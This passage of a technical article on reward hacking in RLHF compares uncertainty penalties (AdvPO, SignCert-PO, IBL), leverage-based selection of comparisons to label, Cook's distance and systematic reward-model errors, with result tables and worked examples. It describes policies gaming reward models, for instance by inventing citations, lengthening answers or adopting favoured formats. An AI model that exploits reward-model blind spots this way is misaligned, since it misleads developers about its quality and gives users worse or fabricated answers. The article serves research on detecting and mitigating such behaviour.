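| AdvPO v. separate penalties | 36.0 – 24.5 | 67 – 30 |
| AdvPO v. ensemble penalty | 43.0 – 30.5 | 77 – 20 |
| AdvPO v. AdvPO without references | 36.5 – 30.5 | 74 – 17 |

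The tests used only 200 prompts for HH and 100 for TL;DR. On HH, separate penalties won on 67 prompts and lost on 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat PPO by 75 to 18, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

But the reference responses explain part of this gain. They were good answers from the dataset, and when PPO also used them, AdvPO's lead on TL;DR shrank from 57 points to 16. A lead of 16 points in 100 comparisons would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Subtracting a fixed reference score doesn't change which policy maximises PPO's objective, so any benefit to PPO probably came from steadier training. In AdvPO the references also change g, by removing components that all answers to a prompt share. Without the references, AdvPO did much worse on TL;DR.

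The choice of checkpoint may also have helped AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. In the experiments with human labels, that reward came from the reward model itself, so this rule could favour an overoptimized policy. For AdvPO, they looked for a checkpoint with high validation reward but no continuous rise in uncertainty, and they tuned the radius b in a similar way. PPO with the same stopping rule would be a fairer baseline. If it did as well as AdvPO, leverage would be useful for deciding when to stop, and the max–min objective would be unnecessary.

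The ensemble penalty in the table uses the three 3-billion-parameter models from the detection experiments. AdvPO also beat five LoRA versions of a reward model, by 65.5 to 19 on HH and 84 to 16 on TL;DR. Zhang and colleagues examined an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models as a detector but didn't include it in these policy comparisons. The results therefore favour AdvPO over ensembles of similar total size but don't show that it can replace an ensemble of full-size models.

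### Shrinking advantages that could change sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, independently test AdvPO and propose an alternative, SignCert-PO. They use Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt (eight in most of their experiments) and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that flips the sign moves the policy in the wrong direction.

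Let a now be a response's advantage, and u its embedding minus the group's mean embedding. The smallest change in the head weights that would flip the sign has length

Δ = |a| / ‖u‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. A positive advantage becomes a − ε‖u‖, which is a √h penalty with the identity matrix in place of the Gram matrix and the group mean as the reference. A negative advantage becomes a + ε‖u‖, so it rises, whereas an ordinary penalty would lower it. If ε‖u‖ is 0.6, an advantage of −1 becomes −0.4 instead of −1.6. SignCert-PO therefore makes the policy learn less from an uncertain score, while an ordinary penalty discourages the response itself.

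SignCert-PO can also reverse the sign of a response's update. It sets ε so that a chosen fraction of the responses in each batch have Δ below ε, and it lets the multiplier for those responses go negative. The best fraction for Pythia 1B was 40%, so training pushed 40% of the responses in the opposite direction from the one their scores implied, and made some below-average responses more likely.

The connection with leverage comes from the Laplace approximation. Ono and colleagues show that if the head weights can vary within an ellipsoid defined by the information matrix A, instead of a sphere, then

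Δ = |a| / √(uᵀA⁻¹u).

This is the advantage divided by its standard error. Under the Gaussian posterior, the chance that the sign is wrong is 16% at a value of 1 and about 2% at a value of 2. SignCert-PO uses the sphere because computing A requires the training comparisons, which are often unavailable for a reward model from another developer. But the sphere treats every direction as equally well determined. In the regression example with two correlated features, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, but their standard errors differ by a factor of more than four. The sphere doesn't account for that difference, so SignCert-PO's results are only indirect evidence about penalizing leverage.

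AdvPO's adjustment depends on each response's embedding, so Ono and colleagues' further claim that a single worst case for the whole policy penalizes reliable and unreliable responses equally isn't quite right. The limitation is that the adjustment depends only on the embedding's component along the current drift.

### Results across six settings

In these experiments, a gold model compared each policy's responses with the dataset's reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won. The ensemble method subtracts a penalty for disagreement among three smaller reward models.

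| Setting | SFT model | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

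AdvPO did far better than plain Dr.GRPO with Pythia 1B, but clearly worse with Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, plain training made the policies worse than the SFT model, while training with AdvPO left them about as good as the SFT model. Ono and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvPO because they found no public code, so differences in implementation may have affected its results.

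The ensemble penalty did worse than plain training in all four TL;DR settings. Replacing the small models with three full-size ones didn't help Pythia 1B, whose win rate was 5.9%. On AlpacaFarm the ensemble penalty did better than plain training, but never beat the SFT model by more than half a point. For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

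Much of the benefit with Pythia 1B came from avoiding a late collapse. Plain Dr.GRPO reached an average of 55.8% at its best point during training before falling to 21.0%. That peak is higher than AdvPO's final result and not far below SignCert-PO's 60.0%. Without a gold model, developers wouldn't know when to stop, so a method that avoids the collapse is still valuable. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed whether or not SignCert-PO was used.

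Cautious optimization was also less necessary with more labels. The Pythia 1B result used one labelled pair per prompt. With five, plain training reached 63.3% and the best SignCert-PO setting reached 68.0%.

Ono and colleagues also tested how much the embeddings contribute. They replaced Δ with a measure that depends only on the size of the advantage, not on a response's distance from the group mean. This version reached 54.3% with Pythia 1B, a gain of 33 points over plain training, compared with 39 for SignCert-PO. Shrinking small advantages was therefore enough to get most of the improvement. A version with the full information matrix might make better use of the embeddings, but they didn't test one.

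In these runs, each training step took about 45–53% longer with AdvPO than with plain Dr.GRPO. SignCert-PO and the ensemble of small models added almost no time, although an ensemble of full-size models needs more memory.

### Dividing the reward by its uncertainty

Another approach discounts an uncertain reward by a percentage instead of subtracting from it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses the score

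μ / (1 + λU),

where μ is the average estimated value of an action, U combines the disagreement of an ensemble with that of simulated annotators, and λ sets the strength of the discount. The score can never turn a positive value negative, which subtraction can.

Dividing reward model scores by uncertainty is risky because the scores have no natural zero. With λ = 1 and U = 3, a response that scores 8 drops to 2, but one that scores −8 rises to −2 and overtakes a response that scores −4 with no uncertainty. Adding a constant to every score would change which scores rise. Discounting the lead over a reference response avoids this problem and resembles the formula r/(1 + h) for the expected true lead. An uncertain response that trails its reference would still move up, as in SignCert-PO.

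Singha tested the method on simulated robots and on grid worlds, where an agent moves between cells and some cells are traps that give a misleading reward. On a 10 × 10 grid, visits to the traps in the last 100 episodes fell 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Most of that fall was intended, since the traps supplied most of the reward. But reaching the goal was worth 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent often failed to reach it, unless movement costs accounted for the difference. An agent can avoid every trap by doing very little, so fewer trap visits alone don't show that the penalty helps.

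### Penalizing distance from typical responses

Other methods measure how unusual a response is instead of how uncertain its score is, so they don't need the preference comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* turns its detector of reward hacking into a penalty called IBL, which subtracts γD from the reward. D is the response's Mahalanobis distance from the SFT model's responses in InfoRM's compressed features. The paper describes this penalty as equivalent to pessimism in InfoRM's feature space, but the earlier caveat about variation between prompts also applies.

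The experiments trained policies on InfoRM with the IBL penalty, with a KL penalty and with neither, and GPT-4 compared their responses. These are the percentages of wins and losses for IBL with Llama 2 7B:

| Prompts | v. no penalty | v. KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 28.2 – 24.2 | 57.0 – 13.0 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 39.2 – 16.3 | 30.0 – 24.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 – 27.6 | 40.6 – 18.6 |
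| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 – 18.1 | 31.5 – 27.3 |

IBL beat training without a penalty mainly on the two sets of safety prompts, and beat the KL penalty mainly on the other two sets. This is probably because the KL penalty made the policy safer but limited its helpfulness, while IBL improved safety with little loss of helpfulness. The pattern was similar for Mistral 7B.

The comparison with ensembles is less informative about the penalty, because nearly all of the advantage came from the reward model. On the helpfulness prompts, InfoRM with IBL beat an ensemble with a variance penalty by 50.3 to 15.9, but InfoRM without IBL had already beaten the same ensemble by 48.7 to 15.6.

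A penalty can also be useful without training the policy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply one to best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden features on typical responses from the language model. The squared prediction error tends to be larger for unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of it from the reward before choosing the best response.

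A simplified version shows how this relates to leverage. Suppose the predictor is a linear map that tries to reproduce an embedding φ from itself, and we fit it by least squares with a penalty λ on its squared weights. If A is the regularized Gram matrix of the typical responses, the prediction error is λA⁻¹φ, and its squared length is

λ²φᵀA⁻²φ.

Leverage, φᵀA⁻¹φ, has one fewer power of A⁻¹ than the squared prediction error. Both are large in directions that the typical responses rarely cover, but the squared prediction error gives more weight to the least-covered directions. The actual predictor is a neural network, so the formula is only a guide.

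Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
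|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the loss of accuracy at large sample sizes, and on GSM8K it beat the best accuracy the reward model reached at any sample size. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so in those tests the penalty was replacing a harmful reward more than correcting a useful one.

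The penalty may also work partly by lowering the rank of answers in the wrong format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer lacked the required marker before the final number, while the answer favoured by the penalty was short, correct and in the required format. The penalty favours typical answers, which are a good choice when the language model usually follows the format and often gets the question right. On a task where the best answer is unusual, the penalty would count against it.

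## Can the diagnostics choose which responses people should label next?

When a reward model is uncertain about a response, developers can ask annotators to judge it, add the judgment to the training data and refit the model. This gives evidence of whether the response is good, whereas a penalty for uncertainty only lowers its score. Labels are expensive, so developers need to find the few responses whose labels would help most. Leverage suits this purpose because it is computed from the same matrix that statisticians use to decide where to measure next when they design experiments.

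### What one more label does

In linear regression with Gram matrix A, measuring the outcome at a new point u changes A to A + uuᵀ. The determinant then grows by a factor that depends only on the point's leverage h:

det(A + uuᵀ) = det(A) · (1 + uᵀA⁻¹u) = det(A) · (1 + h).

This is because A + uuᵀ = A^½(I + ssᵀ)A^½, where s = A^−½u. The middle matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + sᵀs = 1 + h, and its other eigenvalues are all 1.

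The volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the fitted weights is proportional to 1/√det(A). A set of measurements is D-optimal (D for determinant) if it minimizes this volume. Finding the best 500 points among 20,000 is a hard combinatorial problem, but it is easy to search greedily by picking the point with the highest leverage, updating A and repeating.

Labelling a sample also reduces its own leverage from h to h/(1 + h), so a leverage of 9 falls to 0.9. Labelling two identical samples with leverage 9 therefore multiplies the determinant by 19, whereas labelling two with the same leverage in unrelated directions multiplies it by 100. If leverage isn't updated after each choice, a policy that repeats itself could fill the whole list of samples to label with one exploit. The update doesn't depend on the labels, so developers can choose a batch before annotators see any of it.

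### The adjustment for pairs

With comparisons, u is again the difference between the embeddings of a policy sample and its reference response. One comparison adds q·uuᵀ to the information matrix, where q = p(1 − p) and p is the predicted probability that the policy sample wins. This multiplies the matrix's determinant by 1 + qh and reduces the leverage from h to h/(1 + qh). If the leverage is 4, labelling an evenly matched pair reduces it to 2, while labelling a pair whose policy sample is predicted to win with probability 99% reduces it only to 3.85.

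The greedy choice is now the pair with the highest qh. This avoids wasting labels on obvious comparisons but can also steer labels away from reward hacking, because p comes from the reward model. A pair in which an exploit has an undeserved lead of 4.6 points ranks below an evenly matched pair with a twentieth of the leverage. Averaging q over the uncertainty in the lead helps somewhat, raising q for the exploit pair from 0.0099 to about 0.033 when its leverage is 4. Another option is to leave out q, as *RewardUQ* does, and accept some wasted labels.

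The formula is also too optimistic at very high leverage. For an even pair with a leverage of 400, it implies that one label cuts the standard error of the lead from 20 points to 2. But a single choice reveals little more than which response is better, and knowing that would only reduce the standard error to about 12. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) builds on a rule that accounts for this limit. It selects the query with the highest mutual information between the label and the reward model's parameters, which is at most one bit for a choice between two responses.

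### Does D-optimal selection save labels?

*Reviving The Classics* tested D-optimal selection on the last layer of small reward networks, which took embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, eight selection rules each chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000 candidates, and a larger reward model labeled them. The D-optimal rules ranked test responses better, made better best-of-500 selections and varied less between runs than the alternatives, which included choosing the pairs with the smallest or largest predicted difference in reward. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved results further.

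To avoid updating A after every choice, the paper starts from the information matrix of all the candidates and ranks each pair by the derivative of the determinant with respect to that pair's weight. Up to a common factor, this derivative is q·zᵀA⁻¹z, the pair's leverage within the candidate pool. This shortcut reintroduces masking. If 500 candidates share the same exploit and have identical differences and predictions, none can have a pool leverage above 1/500, even if no earlier comparison covers the direction of their difference. Greedy selection using the information matrix of the training comparisons would pick the first of them immediately.

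Language models often supply the labels, and the effect of their biases depends on which comparisons are selected. Suppose a judge model favours long answers to legal questions and short answers to cooking questions. In an even mixture the errors can cancel, but if the selection rule picks mostly legal questions, the reward model learns to overvalue length. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discounts information from a comparison that could equally reflect the judge's bias. It tests this method, called NAOD, on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The table averages results over 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets. Regret measures how far the resulting policy is from one based on a reward model fitted to separate human data.

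| Selection rule | Regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy on human choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82 |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22 |
| Closest predicted contests | 13.42 | 57.10 |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19 |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27 |

D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection but did not improve accuracy. The features had only two dimensions, so the result may not hold for an embedding with thousands.

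Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal selection accounts for how uncertain a lead is but not for how close it is to zero. If the whole confidence interval lies above zero, we know which response is better, however wide the interval is. Their rules favour pairs whose standard error is large relative to the lead, and in their tests the rules needed fewer labels than existing methods. This criterion is right for predicting winners, but policy optimization also depends on the size of a lead. A lead of 8 points with a standard error of 3 almost certainly has the right sign, but at a KL coefficient of 1, changing it by one standard error changes the response's relative probability about twentyfold.

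Cercola and colleagues used their Laplace approximation to choose comparisons during RLHF. For each prompt, the method draws head weights from the posterior and takes the candidate response that scores highest under them. It then pairs that response with a second one, chosen because it also scores well, because it makes the win probability most uncertain, or by a mixture of the two criteria. A separate reward model supplied the preference labels.

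With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy was 59.6% when the rival was the most uncertain candidate, 59.3% when it was a strong candidate, and 56.1% with random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 58.7%, 63.5% and 54.9%, in the same order. Choosing by uncertainty alone gained about 4 points over random pairs in both experiments. The larger experiment was a single run, and random selection did worse in it despite having more data, so accuracy probably varies substantially between runs. Cercola and colleagues did not measure whether the final policy hacked the reward model.

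### UGDA: relabelling the policy's own samples

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, come closest to labelling suspicious policy samples and refitting. Their method, UGDA, works as follows:

1. Train three LoRA versions of a reward model, optimize a policy against their mean score, and save all the responses it generates.
2. Keep the half of the responses on which the three scores have the highest variance.
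3. Of these, keep the half with the highest gradient influence, meaning that their training gradients point in nearly the same direction as those of good validation responses.
4. Ask GPT-4 to rate the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and convert each rating to the matching quantile of each reward model's scores.
5. Refit the reward models to these targets by least squares, then train the policy again.

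UGDA measures uncertainty with ensemble variance rather than leverage. Its influence score sums cosine similarities between gradients over training, without an inverse Hessian. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also relies on disagreement, among small networks that share a frozen embedding. Leverage could replace the variance in step 2 with less computation. Because GPT-4 rates responses individually, the ratings reflect the level of each score, so the right Gram matrix for the relabelled responses would be the one that sums over each response's embedding separately.

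The table shows the average gold reward from a 13-billion-parameter model. The retraining baseline refits the reward models to a random quarter of the policy's responses, also rated by GPT-4.

| Method | Helpful, 2B | Harmless, 2B | Helpful, 7B | Harmless, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| PPO | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble variance penalty | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
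| Retraining baseline | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| UGDA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

2B and 7B are the sizes of the Gemma reward models; the policy always had 7 billion parameters. UGDA scored highest in all four columns. In an ablation, Sun and colleagues replaced the two-stage selection with random selection, variance alone or gradient influence alone, and each version did worse than the full method. This suggests that variance and gradient influence provide different information.

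The size of the gain is less certain. When Sun and colleagues varied the two selection thresholds, the gold reward on harmless prompts with the 2B reward model ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Raising one threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7 changed the reward from 0.62 to 0.41 and then 0.64. A real effect of the threshold would probably be smoother, so chance differences between runs may be as large as UGDA's lead over the baseline. The validation responses in step 3 also came from the dataset's test sets, which could have favoured UGDA if the evaluation used the same prompts.

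### Where the candidates come from

A selection rule can only choose from the responses it receives, and a pool of SFT samples may not contain an exploit that the SFT model rarely produces. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case with one good output and K bad ones that the reward model overrates. The initial model produces a bad output with probability ε, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to.

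For K = 100 and ε = 0.001, their theorem implies that even after 71,000 labels on the initial model's samples, there is a 95% chance that the optimized policy will give a bad output at least 11% of the time. This share approaches 100% as optimization gets stronger. If the samples instead come from a distribution they call the envelope, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct every bad output with 95% probability. The envelope gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability it could have under any policy optimized for a reward close to the current one. In practice, sampling from the envelope resembles sampling from a policy already optimized against the current reward model, with extra weight on that policy's rarer outputs.

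The contrast would be smaller for a real reward model, because a label on one response also affects the scores of similar ones. But in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, labels on envelope samples also reduced reward hacking, while labels on the initial model's samples did not. Developers who select by leverage should therefore include samples from a trial optimization run among the candidates for labeling.

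When the candidates come from the current policy, random selection is a strong baseline. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters directly on comparisons between their own responses. Their active rule chose prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Compared with random selection, it did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some Gemma 2B training runs from collapsing.

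Oh and colleagues used a rule other than leverage, so their result does not test it. D-optimal selection would tend to avoid pairs with large predicted differences, because those pairs have a low q. Last-layer leverage takes far less computation than their rule, but any saving in labels still has to be measured against random samples from the same policy.

### Cook's distance once the label arrives

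Unlike leverage, Cook's distance depends on which response the annotator prefers. The table shows the effect of one label on a policy sample with a predicted lead of 4.6 points, which corresponds to a 99% chance of winning. The calculation approximates the evidence from earlier comparisons as Gaussian, with information matrix A. The last column is the squared change in the head weights, weighted by A, which is Cook's distance before dividing by the number of features.

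| Leverage | Annotator prefers | Lead after refitting | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Policy sample | 4.64 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | Reference | 1.39 | 2.6 |
| 0.04 | Policy sample | 4.60 | 0.000004 |
| 0.04 | Reference | 4.56 | 0.04 |

At a leverage of 4, a label against the higher-scoring response removes most of its lead in score, as expected if the high score was an extrapolation. At 0.04, the same label changes almost nothing, because many earlier comparisons support the lead. In that case, either the annotator made an unusual choice or the reward model has a fault that more labels of this kind will correct only slowly.

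For small changes, the squared change is about (1 − p)²h if the policy sample wins and p²h if it loses. Weighting these by their predicted probabilities gives

p(1 − p)²h + (1 − p)p²h = p(1 − p)h = qh,

which is the quantity that greedy D-optimal selection maximizes. The rule therefore chooses the labels that would change the model most on average if its predicted probabilities were right. In the table's second row, the forecast was 0.04 and the actual change was 65 times as large. Developers could add up the forecasts and the actual changes over a batch of labelled policy samples. If the actual total is much higher, the reward model is overconfident about those responses, and more labels should go to similar ones.

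A large Cook's distance for a single label is weaker evidence, since annotators often disagree. It is still a good reason to ask a second annotator before one annotator's choice changes the scores of many other responses.

No published study appears to have computed Cook's distance for labelled policy samples. UGDA calculates its gradient influence before GPT-4 rates the responses, so unlike Cook's distance, this measure cannot distinguish a surprising rating from an expected one. If the embedding is frozen, computing Cook's distance requires only refitting the head once for each label. Developers who already collect labels on policy samples could test it without new annotation.

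## Which reward errors do leverage and influence miss?

Cook's distance measures how far a new label moves the reward model, but not whether the label reflects what people want. If annotators share a bias, or the embedding lacks a feature that matters, a score can be badly wrong even when it has low leverage and thousands of comparisons support it.

### Sampling error and systematic error

Suppose we could keep collecting comparisons from the same annotators on the same kinds of response, and let w̄ be the head weights that the fit would approach. For a policy sample whose embedding differs from its reference by u, and whose true lead is r*, the error in the predicted lead is

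ŵᵀu − r* = (ŵ − w̄)ᵀu + (w̄ᵀu − r*).

The first term is sampling error, which comes from having a finite set of comparisons. Its variance is approximately the leverage h. The second term, b, is systematic error, which would remain with unlimited data. The expected squared error is about h + b², and leverage omits the b² part.

For example, if we flipped every label in the training data, the fitted weights would change sign and every ranking would reverse. But p(1 − p) would stay the same for every pair, so the leverage of every policy sample would not change either.

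Other measures of uncertainty have the same problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that widely used methods underestimate a model's uncertainty because they don't account for bias. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that if the spread of a model's predictions is a calibrated measure of its uncertainty, that spread cannot also encode bias. It still argues that, in practice, calibrated estimates can be trusted locally. But checking calibration requires correct labels, which biased annotators don't provide.

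### When annotators favour length

Suppose length doesn't affect an answer's value, but annotators choose as though every extra 100 words added half a point. The answers in the data range from very short to very long, and the two in each pair are equally good but 100 words apart. Annotators then pick the longer one 62% of the time, and the fitted weight approaches 0.5 per 100 words. A policy sample 400 words longer than its reference therefore gets a 2-point lead from length alone.

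| Comparisons | Leverage | Standard error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0068 | 0.083 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000068 | 0.0083 | 2 |

With 100 comparisons, the standard error is large enough to cast some doubt on the score, but with 10,000 the systematic error is 24 times the standard error. A penalty of two standard errors then removes only 0.17 of the 2-point overestimate. At a KL coefficient of 0.5, a 2-point overestimate makes the long response about 55 times more likely than it should be. Selecting comparisons by leverage wouldn't help, because the existing ones already seem to cover length well.

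Real data show a similar preference. In the helpfulness dataset used by Min and colleagues, annotators preferred the longer response in 3,492 of 6,121 validation pairs, or 57%. We can't tell from these labels how much of that preference is bias, since longer answers may well be more helpful.

### Can influence functions expose the bias?

Influence functions do depend on the labels, but in this example they assign more influence to the labels that go against the bias. With 10,000 comparisons, each choice of the longer response has an influence of about 0.0006 on the policy sample's score, and each choice of the shorter one about −0.0011. Cook's distance is 2.7 times as large for a choice of the shorter response. A developer who reviewed the most influential comparisons first would start with those in which annotators had resisted the bias.

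No calculation on the comparisons alone can separate annotators' biases from what they value. Annotators who value only quality but are biased towards length produce the same choices as unbiased annotators who value length. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the equivalent result for the scores of several reward models. Adding any mean-zero function of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. Without outside evidence or further assumptions, the scores therefore cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

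A trusted validation set can supply that evidence, but the result depends on which pairs it contains. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used only pairs in which the preferred response was shorter. This set detected flipped labels better than the full validation set. In the example above, however, such a set would mark every choice of a longer response as harmful, even if the annotators were unbiased. It finds labels that reward length, and people then have to judge which are wrong. This may be why reviewers found 38 of the 100 most suspect labels correct. The validation labels also came from the same dataset as the training labels, so a bias shared by all its annotators could affect both.

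Suppose instead that careful reviewers judge a random sample of the pairs and choose the longer response half of the time, while the reward model predicts 62%. With 67 pairs, that gap is two standard errors. This comparison finds the bias without influence functions, but only if somebody thinks to check length. Adding up influences by annotator could then show where the bias came from.

Afrin and Shihab show that when a stronger model is used as the trusted judge, independent noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. If the shared error has a variance of 1 and the judge's own error has a variance of 3, the audit's estimate of the shared variance is 4. Two judges with independent errors would solve this, but such judges are hard to find. The two that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended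 prompts.

### Features that the embedding omits

A reward model can also have a large systematic error when every label is correct. Suppose real citations add 1 point to an answer's true reward and invented ones subtract 2. Annotators check the citations, but the embedding records only whether an answer has citations. Against the same answer without citations, an answer with real citations wins 73% of the time and one with invented citations wins 12%.

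If 95% of the cited answers in the training data have real citations, answers with citations win 70% of the time overall, and the fitted weight on citations is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.02 after 10,000 such comparisons. A policy that learns to invent citations then receives a reward of 0.85 for something worth −2, an error of 130 standard errors. Real and invented citations have the same embedding and therefore the same leverage, so no leverage cut-off can separate them. Feature collapse causes the same problem when training removes a distinction that the embedding once contained.

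The reward model's 70% also treats the disagreement in these labels as random variation among annotators, when answers with invented citations lose because of a feature the model lacks. Jiménez and colleagues describe this general pattern, in which bias inflates the estimated noise in the data while the model's estimated uncertainty is too low.

Influence functions computed from this embedding can't distinguish the two kinds of citation either. They can show that a policy sample's score depends on comparisons involving answers with citations, and a reader who then checks the citations may discover the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to compressing many human aims into one score, which can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

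When nothing in the embedding predicts the omitted feature, its effect looks like independent noise added to the true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls the resulting form of overoptimization the most fundamental and unavoidable. If the true reward and the noise each have a variance of 1, the response with the highest proxy reward out of 16 has an expected proxy reward of 2.5 but an expected true reward of only 1.25. More comparisons lower the leverage of all 16 responses but don't change this gap.

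### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Reward ensembles provided early evidence of the same limit. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that even ensembles with separate pretraining runs reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. They identified five hacks that the ensemble's members all rewarded:

- Assistants answered in lists about half of the time, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data.
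- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters that appeared in the same order in both, with gaps allowed, doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers.

A short, vague summary contains little that could be wrong, and the reward for factual consistency didn't measure how informative a summary was.

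Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, and recommend measures that account for distance from the training data. Leverage grows with distance, so it could flag the doubled summaries if the data covered length thinly, but it would probably miss the lists. The paper's helpfulness reward models were trained on about 22,000 pairs. If lists appeared independently in the two responses, about 3,200 of those pairs compared a list with another format. A policy sample that differed from its reference only in being a list would then have a leverage of about 0.001.

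Disagreement within an ensemble can be lowest when the error is largest. Suppose five reward models share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each also has an independent error of 0.5. Their scores typically differ from their average by 0.45 points, while the average itself is off by about 2. Adding more models wouldn't remove the shared error. If the five models instead share no error but each has an independent error of 2, the typical disagreement is 1.8 points and the average is off by only 0.9. In one audit by Afrin and Shihab, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

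### Errors on ordinary responses

Some reward errors occur on ordinary responses. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, show that reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers when the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. A Skywork reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

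Accuracy on preference benchmarks hardly reveals this problem, because most benchmark pairs have one response that is clearly better. Viswanathan and colleagues analyse a reward model in which each level of quality adds one point and an irrelevant preference adds or subtracts up to half a point. This model always ranks a better response above a worse one, so it can score 100% on such a benchmark. But the rewards it gives two equally good responses differ by more than a quarter of a point 56% of the time. A policy can learn what the irrelevant preference favours and increase its reward without improving its answers.

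Their remedy runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off, and uses the variation in scores to group responses into ties. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, policies trained on the grouped rewards were never significantly worse than policies trained on the raw scores, and were often much better. The standard error √h could be used in a similar way with a single pass. However, grouping by uncertainty removes only uncertain differences. The length bias in the earlier example is 24 standard errors at 10,000 comparisons, so grouping would not remove it.

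### Good responses that look like extrapolation

Leverage also produces false alarms. A response better than anything in the training data may have a poorly determined score because annotators have never seen anything like it.

Suppose a new kind of response has a predicted lead of 5 points over its reference and a leverage of 9, so its standard error is 3 points. A familiar response has a predicted lead of 1 point and a standard error of 0.2. With a penalty of two standard errors, the new response scores −1 and the familiar one scores 0.6, so the policy learns to prefer the familiar one. But if the errors are independent and Gaussian with these standard errors, the new response has a 91% chance of being better.

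A strict penalty can be reasonable if a bad response would do serious harm. Otherwise it blocks improvements, and the loss is greater the more the policy could improve by moving away from the training data. Annotators could resolve the doubt directly by comparing the two responses, but the penalty makes the new response rarer, so they become less likely to see it.

### Dropping irrelevant features

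InfoRM, the reward model from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, discards features that don't help predict annotators' choices. This reduces irrelevant variation, which can produce arbitrary scores and hide unusual responses, as it may have done in an ordinary reward model's features.

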